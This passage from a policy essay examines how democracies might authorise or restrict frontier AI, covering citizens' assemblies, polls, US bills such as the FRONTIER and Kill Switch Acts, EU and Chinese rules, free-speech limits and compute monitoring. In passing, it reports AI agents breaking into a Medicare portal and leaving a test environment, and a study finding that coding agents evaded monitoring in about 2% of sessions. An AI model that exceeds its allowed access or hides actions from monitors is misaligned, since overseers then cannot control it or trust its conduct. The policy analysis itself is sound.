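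Citizens' assemblies and referendums are better suited to deciding whether to permit superintelligence than to deciding on individual models, and Ireland has used them together. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens studied the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. Politicians had expected voters to be more cautious, but in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The process took about a year and a half from the assembly's first meeting, which is far too long for an emergency but not for a decision about superintelligence.

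A referendum can also stop a technology after its developer has paid for it. Austria had finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf when 50.5% of voters rejected it in a referendum in November 1978. The government had supported the plant but accepted the result, and the plant never opened. Whether so narrow a majority should settle such a question is debatable, but the losing side at least had an equal vote.

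### How Britain arrived at 14 days

Britain's rule on embryo research shows how several of these institutions can work in sequence. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Scientists could now study human embryos in a laboratory. Some people considered this a way to relieve infertility, while others considered it the killing of human beings. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian.

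In 1984 the committee proposed that a new statutory authority should license embryo research, and that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point, a structure called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. The limit did not follow from biology alone, since someone who values embryos from conception has no reason to accept day 14. Warnock wanted a fixed number because anyone can count days. The committee published its report with the objections of three members who opposed all embryo research and four others who opposed creating embryos specifically for it.

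Parliament argued about the proposal for years before adopting it. In February 1985, the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents used up the time available and it never became law. That year, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which followed the 14-day limit. The government consulted the public and offered Parliament a choice between banning research and permitting it under licence. In April 1990, members voted by 364 to 193 to permit the research. The resulting act made it a crime to exceed the limit and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses each project.

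The losers had reasons to accept the outcome. They had put their case to a committee, to the public and twice to the Commons. They also won a legal limit on research, which scientists cannot change by themselves. The authority has since recommended a limit of 28 days, but only Parliament can make that change.

An AI regulator could copy Britain's division of labour on embryo research, in which a mixed committee proposes a limit, elected members set it and an agency decides individual cases. The timetable would be harder to copy. Britain could take 12 years from the first IVF birth to pass its law because nobody came close to growing an embryo for 14 days until 2016. The limit therefore stopped almost no research for a quarter of a century, whereas a ceiling on AI capability might stop a product that a company was about to sell. AI also has no measure as easy to count as days, as the dispute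 over perplexity shows. Even so, the voluntary body of 1985 suggests that a developer-supported system can work until a law is passed if its rules are public and legislators intend to replace it.

### Assemblies, polls and ballots as mandates

Several groups of citizens have deliberated about AI. In 2019, two English juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients but cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. In 2023, the 11 members of Britain's People's Panel on AI followed events around the first international AI safety summit and called for a global governing body that would include citizens. In 2024, about 450 people in Taiwan discussed AI-generated scam advertisements online and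 supported making platforms liable for them, and the legislature passed a law against such fraud within months.

These results suggest that ordinary people can make careful distinctions about AI once they have time and information. They provide little evidence about frontier development, because the organisers did not ask any of these groups whether a developer should be allowed to build a more capable model.

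Small groups can differ from the public by chance. Suppose that 55% of the population would support a restriction after hearing the evidence. A random assembly of 100 people would have about a 13% chance of containing fewer than 50 supporters. With 1,000 people, the chance of supporters being a minority falls below 0.1%, but a group that large is harder to brief and costs more. Real assemblies are also less representative than random ones, because many people decline the invitation and those who accept may care more about the subject. An assembly is therefore more useful for working out which conditions people would accept than for settling a close vote.

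Polls reach more people but require less of them. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all of them.

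These consistent results make it hard to argue that the public wants developers to go as fast as they can. But someone who says AI is developing too fast might want stricter tests, a slower pace or a permanent ban. Respondents also did not have to weigh what they might give up, such as an earlier cure for a disease. A poll could meet the Statement on Superintelligence's condition of strong public support one year and fail it the next.

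On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, and according to Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes show that opposition is strong enough to win elections, which polls cannot show. But they provide only a narrow mandate on AI. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so a voter who likes AI could sensibly have voted against a data centre next door. The results also cover only places where somebody had put the question on the ballot, and a developer that loses in one town can build in another. A legislator could cite the results as a reason to regulate data centres, but not as evidence that voters want to forbid a particular model.

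### What is owed to people in other countries

None of these procedures gives a say to people outside the country that decides. Foreigners bear part of the risk when the US government permits a model, as Australians did when an OpenAI agent broke into their Medicare portal. They also lose the benefits if the government forbids one. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the June directive cut off foreign nationals by design, including citizens of allied countries, just as the G7 nations were meeting. According to Axios, some foreign governments began to doubt whether they could depend on the United States.

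Under one democratic principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin has pointed out that, taken literally, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. A narrower principle gives a say only to people subject to a state's laws. This would exclude most foreigners, even though the directive's rules on who could use the models applied specifically to them.

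The Espoo Convention of 1991 gives countries a say, but no veto, over projects in neighbouring countries that may harm their environment. A country planning something like a nuclear plant near a border must notify the neighbours the project may harm, consult them, and let their public comment on the same terms as its own. For AI, a similar duty could require a government to warn others before it permits a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, share what their defenders need to know, and explain any restriction that applies only to foreigners. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so it might resist such a duty for AI.

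Even the basic terms of the unpublished framework are unclear. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI, which helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, might lose early access to models that British citizens will use.

People outside the United States may also want different things. An Ipsos survey in 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A restriction that reflected American opinion would therefore overrule many people abroad who would rather take the risk.

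### Does strong control concentrate power?

An authority that can forbid the most capable AI can also decide who gets to use it. Under the US order, the government may have a model before the trusted partners do, and one of the agencies involved, the NSA, also gathers foreign intelligence. An administration could use early access to find weaknesses in other countries' systems before anyone repairs them. It could also demand changes to a model's answers about politics in return for permission. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI might seize power, because it would no longer need soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate.

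This is a serious argument against strong control, but leaving developers alone does not remove the danger. A company far ahead of its competitors would also have exclusive access, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Public control can disperse power if it forces a leading company to share information and submit to outside checks. It can also concentrate power if the same few officials set the standard, apply it and choose who benefits.

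Suppose, with invented numbers, that control reduces the chance of an AI disaster by one percentage point but makes lasting authoritarian rule more likely. Someone who considers such rule half as bad as the disaster should support control only if it adds less than two percentage points to the chance of authoritarian rule. Nobody can measure either effect well. But the added risk of authoritarian rule depends heavily on how a government designs the system, so people who disagree about how much control reduces the risk of disaster can still agree on safeguards.

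The most useful safeguard is to separate the roles. One body could set the threshold, another test the models and a third hear appeals, with none of them choosing commercial partners. Legislators from opposition parties could see the classified evidence, and the authority could publish the number of its refusals and the reasons for them once secrecy was no longer necessary. The law could also limit the authority to blocking or delaying a model, so that it could not dictate the opinions in the model's output or take the model for the government's exclusive use. These limits would slow decisions and let some mistakes through, and they would do little against a government willing to ignore its own courts. A new licensing power would give such a government one more means of coercion, so opponents of control would have good reason to withhold that power.

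## What legal powers would a permitting authority need?

A legislature has several options between leaving developers alone and banning their work, so people who distrust a licensing power may still accept a weaker one. The table lists seven powers, from weakest to strongest. An authority needs more evidence and staff to use the stronger powers well, and its mistakes with them do more harm.

| Power | What the authority must be able to do | Error to fear most |
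|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Read developers' reports and notice what is false or missing | Learning of a danger without being able to act |
| Duty of care | Say which precautions are reasonable, often in court | Acting only after the harm, or judging with hindsight |
| Inspection | Test models and examine records with its own experts | Giving the public false confidence |
| Approval before release | Decide on every covered model in reasonable time | Blocking useful models, or endorsing a dangerous one |
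| Approval before training | Judge a model that does not exist yet | Stopping harmless research while missing danger elsewhere |
| Emergency shutdown | Recognise a crisis within hours and reach whoever can stop the system | Cutting off hospitals and businesses over a false alarm |
| Ban | Define the forbidden system and recognise it | Giving up its benefits for good |

### What the law already requires

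American states have mostly required only disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't give anyone the power to block a model.

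New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

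Illinois legislators passed their own frontier safety bill in 2026. Shortly afterward, two members of the House of Representatives published a federal draft, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Another federal bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, is also about disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that companies have asked for one national set of transparency requirements to replace the states' different ones.

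The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

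The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change these fines. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the limit is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

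China requires something close to approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for providers to test a service on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The service must also decline at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.

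These tests mainly check for content such as incitement against the state, discrimination and false information. A model could pass them and still be able to break into a power company's network. The rules also do not control training or internal use, because they exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. China therefore has a stronger power than the EU over a model's release, but uses it mostly to control content.

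### A duty to take reasonable care

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps.

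The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A coalition of advocacy groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had urged senators to let the government, not companies, set binding standards, to require independent audits, and to let states go further.

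A duty of care requires reasonable precautions but does not list every one. American courts often decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents an expected loss of $100 million, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. If the safeguard is only a fifth as effective, it prevents an expected loss of $20 million, and the developer may reasonably leave it out. Estimates of AI risk can easily be wrong by a factor of five, so honest experts could testify on both sides.

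Lawsuits can also end without clarifying whether AI companies owe a duty of care. Reason (2025) expected two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, to answer that question. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, and a settlement sets no precedent. A statute could create the duty and let a regulator publish examples of adequate precautions, so developers would not have to wait for a disaster and a trial to learn what the law requires.

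### Testing without the power to refuse

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, resembles a licensing law. It would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. They would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

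But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully and got terrible results could still release the model. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, possibly including licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The programme is a reasonable way to gather evidence before choosing a stronger power, provided no catastrophe happens in the meantime.

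MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* calls the bill a great first step, but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, argues that without such disclosure the government would learn of a dangerous ability only when the developer was about to release the model.

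A deadline can also weaken a testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which the US government's testing centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed the deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether the centre had enough staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

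The *FRONTIER Act*, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026, relies on outside checks too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes its three tiers. Any developer of a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on each new model. Developers that had also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

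The verifiers would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill's July text (2026) defines this as a level at which the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That definition is lenient because it compares releasing a model with never releasing it, and leaves out the option of making it safer first. The system with a 2% risk in the earlier example would pass, because its expected benefit of 98 exceeds its expected loss of 20, even though halving the risk was worth a delay.

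### Approval before release or training

In early December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They compare it with a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

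An approval law has to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Suppose it can assess 20 models a year and developers submit 30. If the law treats silence as approval, ten models a year are released unassessed. If it treats silence as refusal, 20 models are waiting after two years, and a new applicant waits a year. It might be better to let the authority extend the deadline once for a stated reason, and to send models that closely resemble an approved one through a shorter review.

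Approval before training has no such remedy, because the authority must judge the developer's plans, its security and the results from smaller models instead of a finished model. None of the laws in California, New York, the EU or China requires this approval. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model's development, but only in an emergency. That may be the right limit while forecasts of a model's abilities are poor, although the government would usually step in after the developer had paid for much of the work.

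### Who could pull the plug

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a material and foreseeable risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill doesn't specify how likely such an incident must be for the risk to count as material. A threshold of 1% would let the secretary act often, while waiting for a 50% chance would almost always mean acting too late.

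A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it, a requirement that would have helped Anthropic in June.

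These are real safeguards, but until a provisional order became final, a court could review it only on constitutional grounds. The June directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order that long would have ended before any judge could consider whether the evidence justified it.

The July text would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid the procedure by citing another reason. The officials behind the June directive could have argued that at least one of their reasons, concern about Chinese access, fell outside it.

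The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would instead give the decision to the secretary of homeland security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Large AI companies would have to keep the technical means to slow, restrict or shut down their systems. The secretary could order them to use those means after an incident such as sabotage of a shutdown command, loss of control, or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage.

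The trigger is too narrow in some respects. It excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI might have argued that the exclusion applied even though the agents had left the test environment. The bill also seems to leave out models that a developer uses only internally, because it applies to companies that make the system available to others.

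In other respects the trigger is very broad. An AI system that concealed an action from a monitor would count, with no minimum amount of harm. Zhang's study found that coding agents evaded monitoring in about 2% of real sessions, so the secretary might have legal grounds for an order against almost any large developer at almost any time. The main protection is that the response must be proportionate. The order has no expiry date, and a developer's petition counts as refused if the secretary does not answer it within five days.

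Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would shut down an AI system, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names a decision-maker but is still open to the objection about what would be shut off and when. A shutdown could itself do harm if hospitals or power companies relied on the model, so the bill requires officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and measures such as moving users to an earlier version. Developers should have to test that fallback before an emergency, because they could not set it up within an hour during one.

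### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar propose the strongest powers in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

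Under a ban, the authority doesn't have to weigh benefits against risks in each case, but the ban's scope depends heavily on how it defines the prohibited systems. Sanders and Casar would cover any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Models have already beaten experts on virology questions and earned gold-medal scores in mathematics, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers products now on sale. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence more narrowly, requiring that a system also be able to work by itself for long periods towards broad goals, and potentially to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

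The pause ends when the agency is ready, so a president who opposed AI could prolong it by being slow to appoint staff, and one who favoured AI could end it with weak rules. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a date on which it must vote on whether to continue the pause.

### The American bills side by side

| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | Proof required | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
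| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Written finding, and adequate evidence at any hearing | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing in the department, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Homeland security secretary | A determination that it happened, with no stated standard | None | Petition within 48 hours, appeals court within 60 days |
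| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release without taking part in testing | Congress, in the bill itself; the Energy Department runs the tests | Failure to take part or hand over material | Programme ends after seven years | No special procedure |
| Senate draft, as Stan describes it | A model judged unsafe | The government, with its exact powers under discussion | No published standard | No published limit | Federal court |
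| Ban proposed by Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, or any advanced development during the pause | New cabinet-level agency | None given in the sponsors' summary | Permanent ban; pause until rules are ready | None given in the sponsors' summary |

None of these was law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Legislators can reintroduce a lapsed bill but have to start again.

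The bills also differ on state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Developers would have up to a year to publish the new federal safety frameworks, but the clause overriding state law has no such delay, so for some months neither the state requirements nor the federal one might apply. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill, like the two competing bills from December, leaves stronger state laws in place.

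### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would endanger national security. A requirement to get permission before publishing a model's weights could count as a prior restraint if the weights are speech.

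The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the source code was speech and the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final ruling came. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001, however, a third appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

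Model weights are harder to classify than either program. Researchers share them to exchange ideas and study how models work, which favours protecting them as speech. But unlike Bernstein's program, which a person wrote and others could read, weights are produced by a training run and hardly anyone can interpret them directly. A court might therefore treat weights more like a machine than a book. In May 2025, a federal judge in the *Garcia* case declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

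A law would have a better chance in court if it regulated a measurable ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and not the opinions in a model's output. Copying the safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965 would also help. The Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must decide promptly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does better at targeting measurable abilities than at providing these safeguards.

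Restrictions on open-weight models carry the greatest constitutional risk, because a developer that keeps its weights secret and sells access has a weaker argument that a restriction stops it from publishing them. Open-weight models are also the ones nobody can recall after release. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. Disclosure requirements carry less risk, but the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2024, for example, an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated controversial content.

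### What an agency can do without Congress

Even if the Constitution permits a restriction, an agency needs a statute that authorises it. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. A regulator that relied on a broad reading of an old law to license frontier models would probably lose if a court ruled on the question. Export controls are unusually attractive to the executive partly because Congress has exempted them from most of the ordinary procedures for making rules and challenging them in court.

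The Supreme Court also held in 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud in its own proceedings, because the defendant was entitled to a jury. A developer could raise a similar objection to the Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security fine the developer up to $20 million a day after a hearing in the department. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by requiring the attorney general to go to court to collect its penalties of up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order.

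Even under an explicit law, an agency that fills in the details must publish a draft rule, consider comments and explain its final choice. The 16 major rules that the US Government Accountability Office studied in 2009 had taken about four years on average. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for three sets of rules, and the Kill Switch Act would allow only 90 days for its own. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and a hasty rule is easier to overturn in court.

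Congress can avoid part of the delay by setting the first thresholds itself, but under the July FRONTIER Act the regulator could then only raise the computing threshold, not lower it. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model as capable as one that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need an eighth as many and would fall below the threshold. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the energy secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, but Congress would have to pass a law to approve it. The Kill Switch Act has officials update its main definitions every year, which keeps them current but gives the executive more control over who is covered.

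### Does licensing protect the leading companies?

Much of the cost of getting a licence doesn't depend on the size of the company. If tests, lawyers and delay cost $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of its revenue, and one with $50 million spends 40%. Small companies may then give up or sell themselves to a larger rival. There is some evidence of this effect from Europe's privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated.

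The argument is weaker for companies that build frontier models from scratch. They already spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $20 million licence would add 4% to the cost of a $500 million project, and the price of chips keeps out far more competitors than the licence does. The FRONTIER Act's tiers would also exempt small developers from the audits. But the Act's definition counts the original training as well as later changes, so a small company that adapted an open-weight frontier model might become a frontier developer and have to publish a report. Congress could avoid this by covering only changes that use a substantial amount of computing power or add a dangerous ability.

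Exempting small companies is also risky. The Kill Switch Act applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology, but a start-up with a stolen or open-weight model could do as much damage as a large company. The FRONTIER Act is better here because its emergency orders apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Unlike an annual audit, which burdens even companies that do nothing wrong, an emergency power has little effect on a company unless the government uses it.

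The companies with the most to gain from licensing do not all support strict rules. The *Washington Examiner* article "The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill" reported industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan. These objections are some evidence against the theory that large developers want regulation to keep out rivals, although a company could dislike audits and still welcome a licence that competitors cannot easily get.

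Slower access to useful tools may matter more than the effect on competition. In an August letter, Adam Schiff's office (2026) described a frontier model whose refusals made it hard to use for investigating and responding to cyberattacks. The office warned that if American models seemed unreliable because of a secret government process, buyers at home and abroad might turn to Chinese ones. The United States could then lose the business and some of the safety it wanted. Schiff nevertheless proposed a licensing law four months later, so he evidently thinks published rules would avoid much of this damage.

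Whether licensing is worthwhile depends on how many harmless models the authority holds up. Suppose it reviews 100 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and its tests catch 90% of dangerous models but also flag 10% of harmless ones. On average, it would block 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones. If each blocked harmless model costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, licensing is worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous one prevents more than about $5.4 billion of expected harm. Cutting false alarms to 2% would lower that figure to about $1.1 billion. A legislature could therefore start with inspection and a short-term emergency power, measure how often the tests are wrong, and require approval only for the kinds of danger the tests detect reliably.

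## Can a government enforce a restriction at home?

A licensing law achieves little if developers expect to profit from breaking it. To enforce the law, an authority must detect breaches, prove them, impose penalties that outweigh the gain, and stop the forbidden activity. An inspector who finds a hidden training run still needs records to prove the breach in court, and the developer usually holds those records. The authority also needs the power to halt the activity directly, because a fine imposed two years later does not stop a dangerous model.

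In June 2026 the US government got two of Anthropic's models taken offline within hours, because Anthropic controlled the computers they ran on and chose to comply. A developer that hid a training run or had already published a model's weights would be much harder to stop.

### Why regulators count chips

An authority can count a company's chips more easily than it can see the company's ideas or data. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies. By comparison, nuclear exporters control goods that have both civilian and weapons uses, and each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. A government can therefore find out who has bought large numbers of chips by asking a few sellers. Belfield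 thought oversight could focus on the five to ten largest AI companies.

The size of a training run determines how many chips it needs. Suppose a developer wants to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in several American laws and bills, in 100 days. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at best. In practice, training might achieve about 40% of that, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the run needs

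10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 29,000 chips.

With their cooling and other equipment, that many chips draw roughly 40 megawatts. The developer could hardly hide such a site from its electricity supplier. It could use half as many chips if it took 200 days, but would lose time to its competitors. Newer chips do more operations a second, so a register should record total computing power as well as the number of chips.

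The reporting threshold for sites has to match the one for training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report computing clusters with a peak capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. By the figures above, a cluster of that size has 100,000 chips and could finish the run in 29 days. A site with 29,000 chips could do the same run in 100 days, but would have fallen below the threshold. The order also required developers to report the run itself, but officials would have had no register of smaller sites to help them check for unreported runs.

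### What a compute threshold misses

Better training methods reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. If efficiency triples every year, then two years later the same capability needs only

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

A developer could do this in 100 days with about 3,200 chips, and a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would not apply. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would still cover the run, but only for about another five weeks. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then apply to more and more developers, many of them harmless.

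Meanwhile, the largest runs may keep growing. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations might be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Monitoring would then become easier for the newest capabilities and harder for older ones. A compute threshold is therefore better for controlling who reaches a new level first than for permanently preventing anyone from gaining a capability.

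Developers can also split a run between sites, for example by training on ten sites with 2,900 chips each. The sites have to exchange data, which slows the work, but researchers have found ways to exchange much less. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers in several countries. That run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold, so it does not show that a secret frontier run would work. Belfield still lists advances in distributed training among the developments that would weaken the case for governing AI through compute. A law can apply the threshold to the whole run, wherever the operations take place, but the authority then has to discover that ten apparently separate sites are working together.

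A model can improve after its original training run. Several American laws and bills count later training towards the total computing power, which prevents a developer from stopping just below the threshold and continuing under another name. Extra computing while the model is in use is harder to count. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers to obtain some of the large model's abilities with far less computing power.

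### Open weights

An order to stop running a model has no effect on copies that other people have already downloaded. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk and downloads in a little over two hours at a gigabit a second. An emergency order issued the morning after the model's release could make websites remove the files, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it, remove its safeguards, and pass it on.

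Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Before publication, the obvious chokepoint is the developer. After publication, an authority can still put pressure on large cloud providers, because running thousands of copies at once takes a lot of chips. That would limit large-scale misuse but would not stop a criminal group that needed only one copy.

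A law that forbids the release of a model should also set security requirements, because a developer that obeys the ban could still have the model's weights stolen, which has the same effect as publishing them. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved their security since then.

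### Registers, reports and inspections

No single tool would detect every breach, but each makes it harder to evade the others.

| Tool | What an authority can learn | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of data centres | Where large numbers of chips are and who owns them | Divide the chips among sites below the reporting size |
| Reports by cloud providers | Which customers rent enough computing power for a large run | Rent from several providers under different names |
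| Usage reports and inspections | Whether the chips are doing what their owner declared | Disguise training as work for customers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | What staff know about the purpose of a run and its test results | Tell few people, or make staff afraid to speak |

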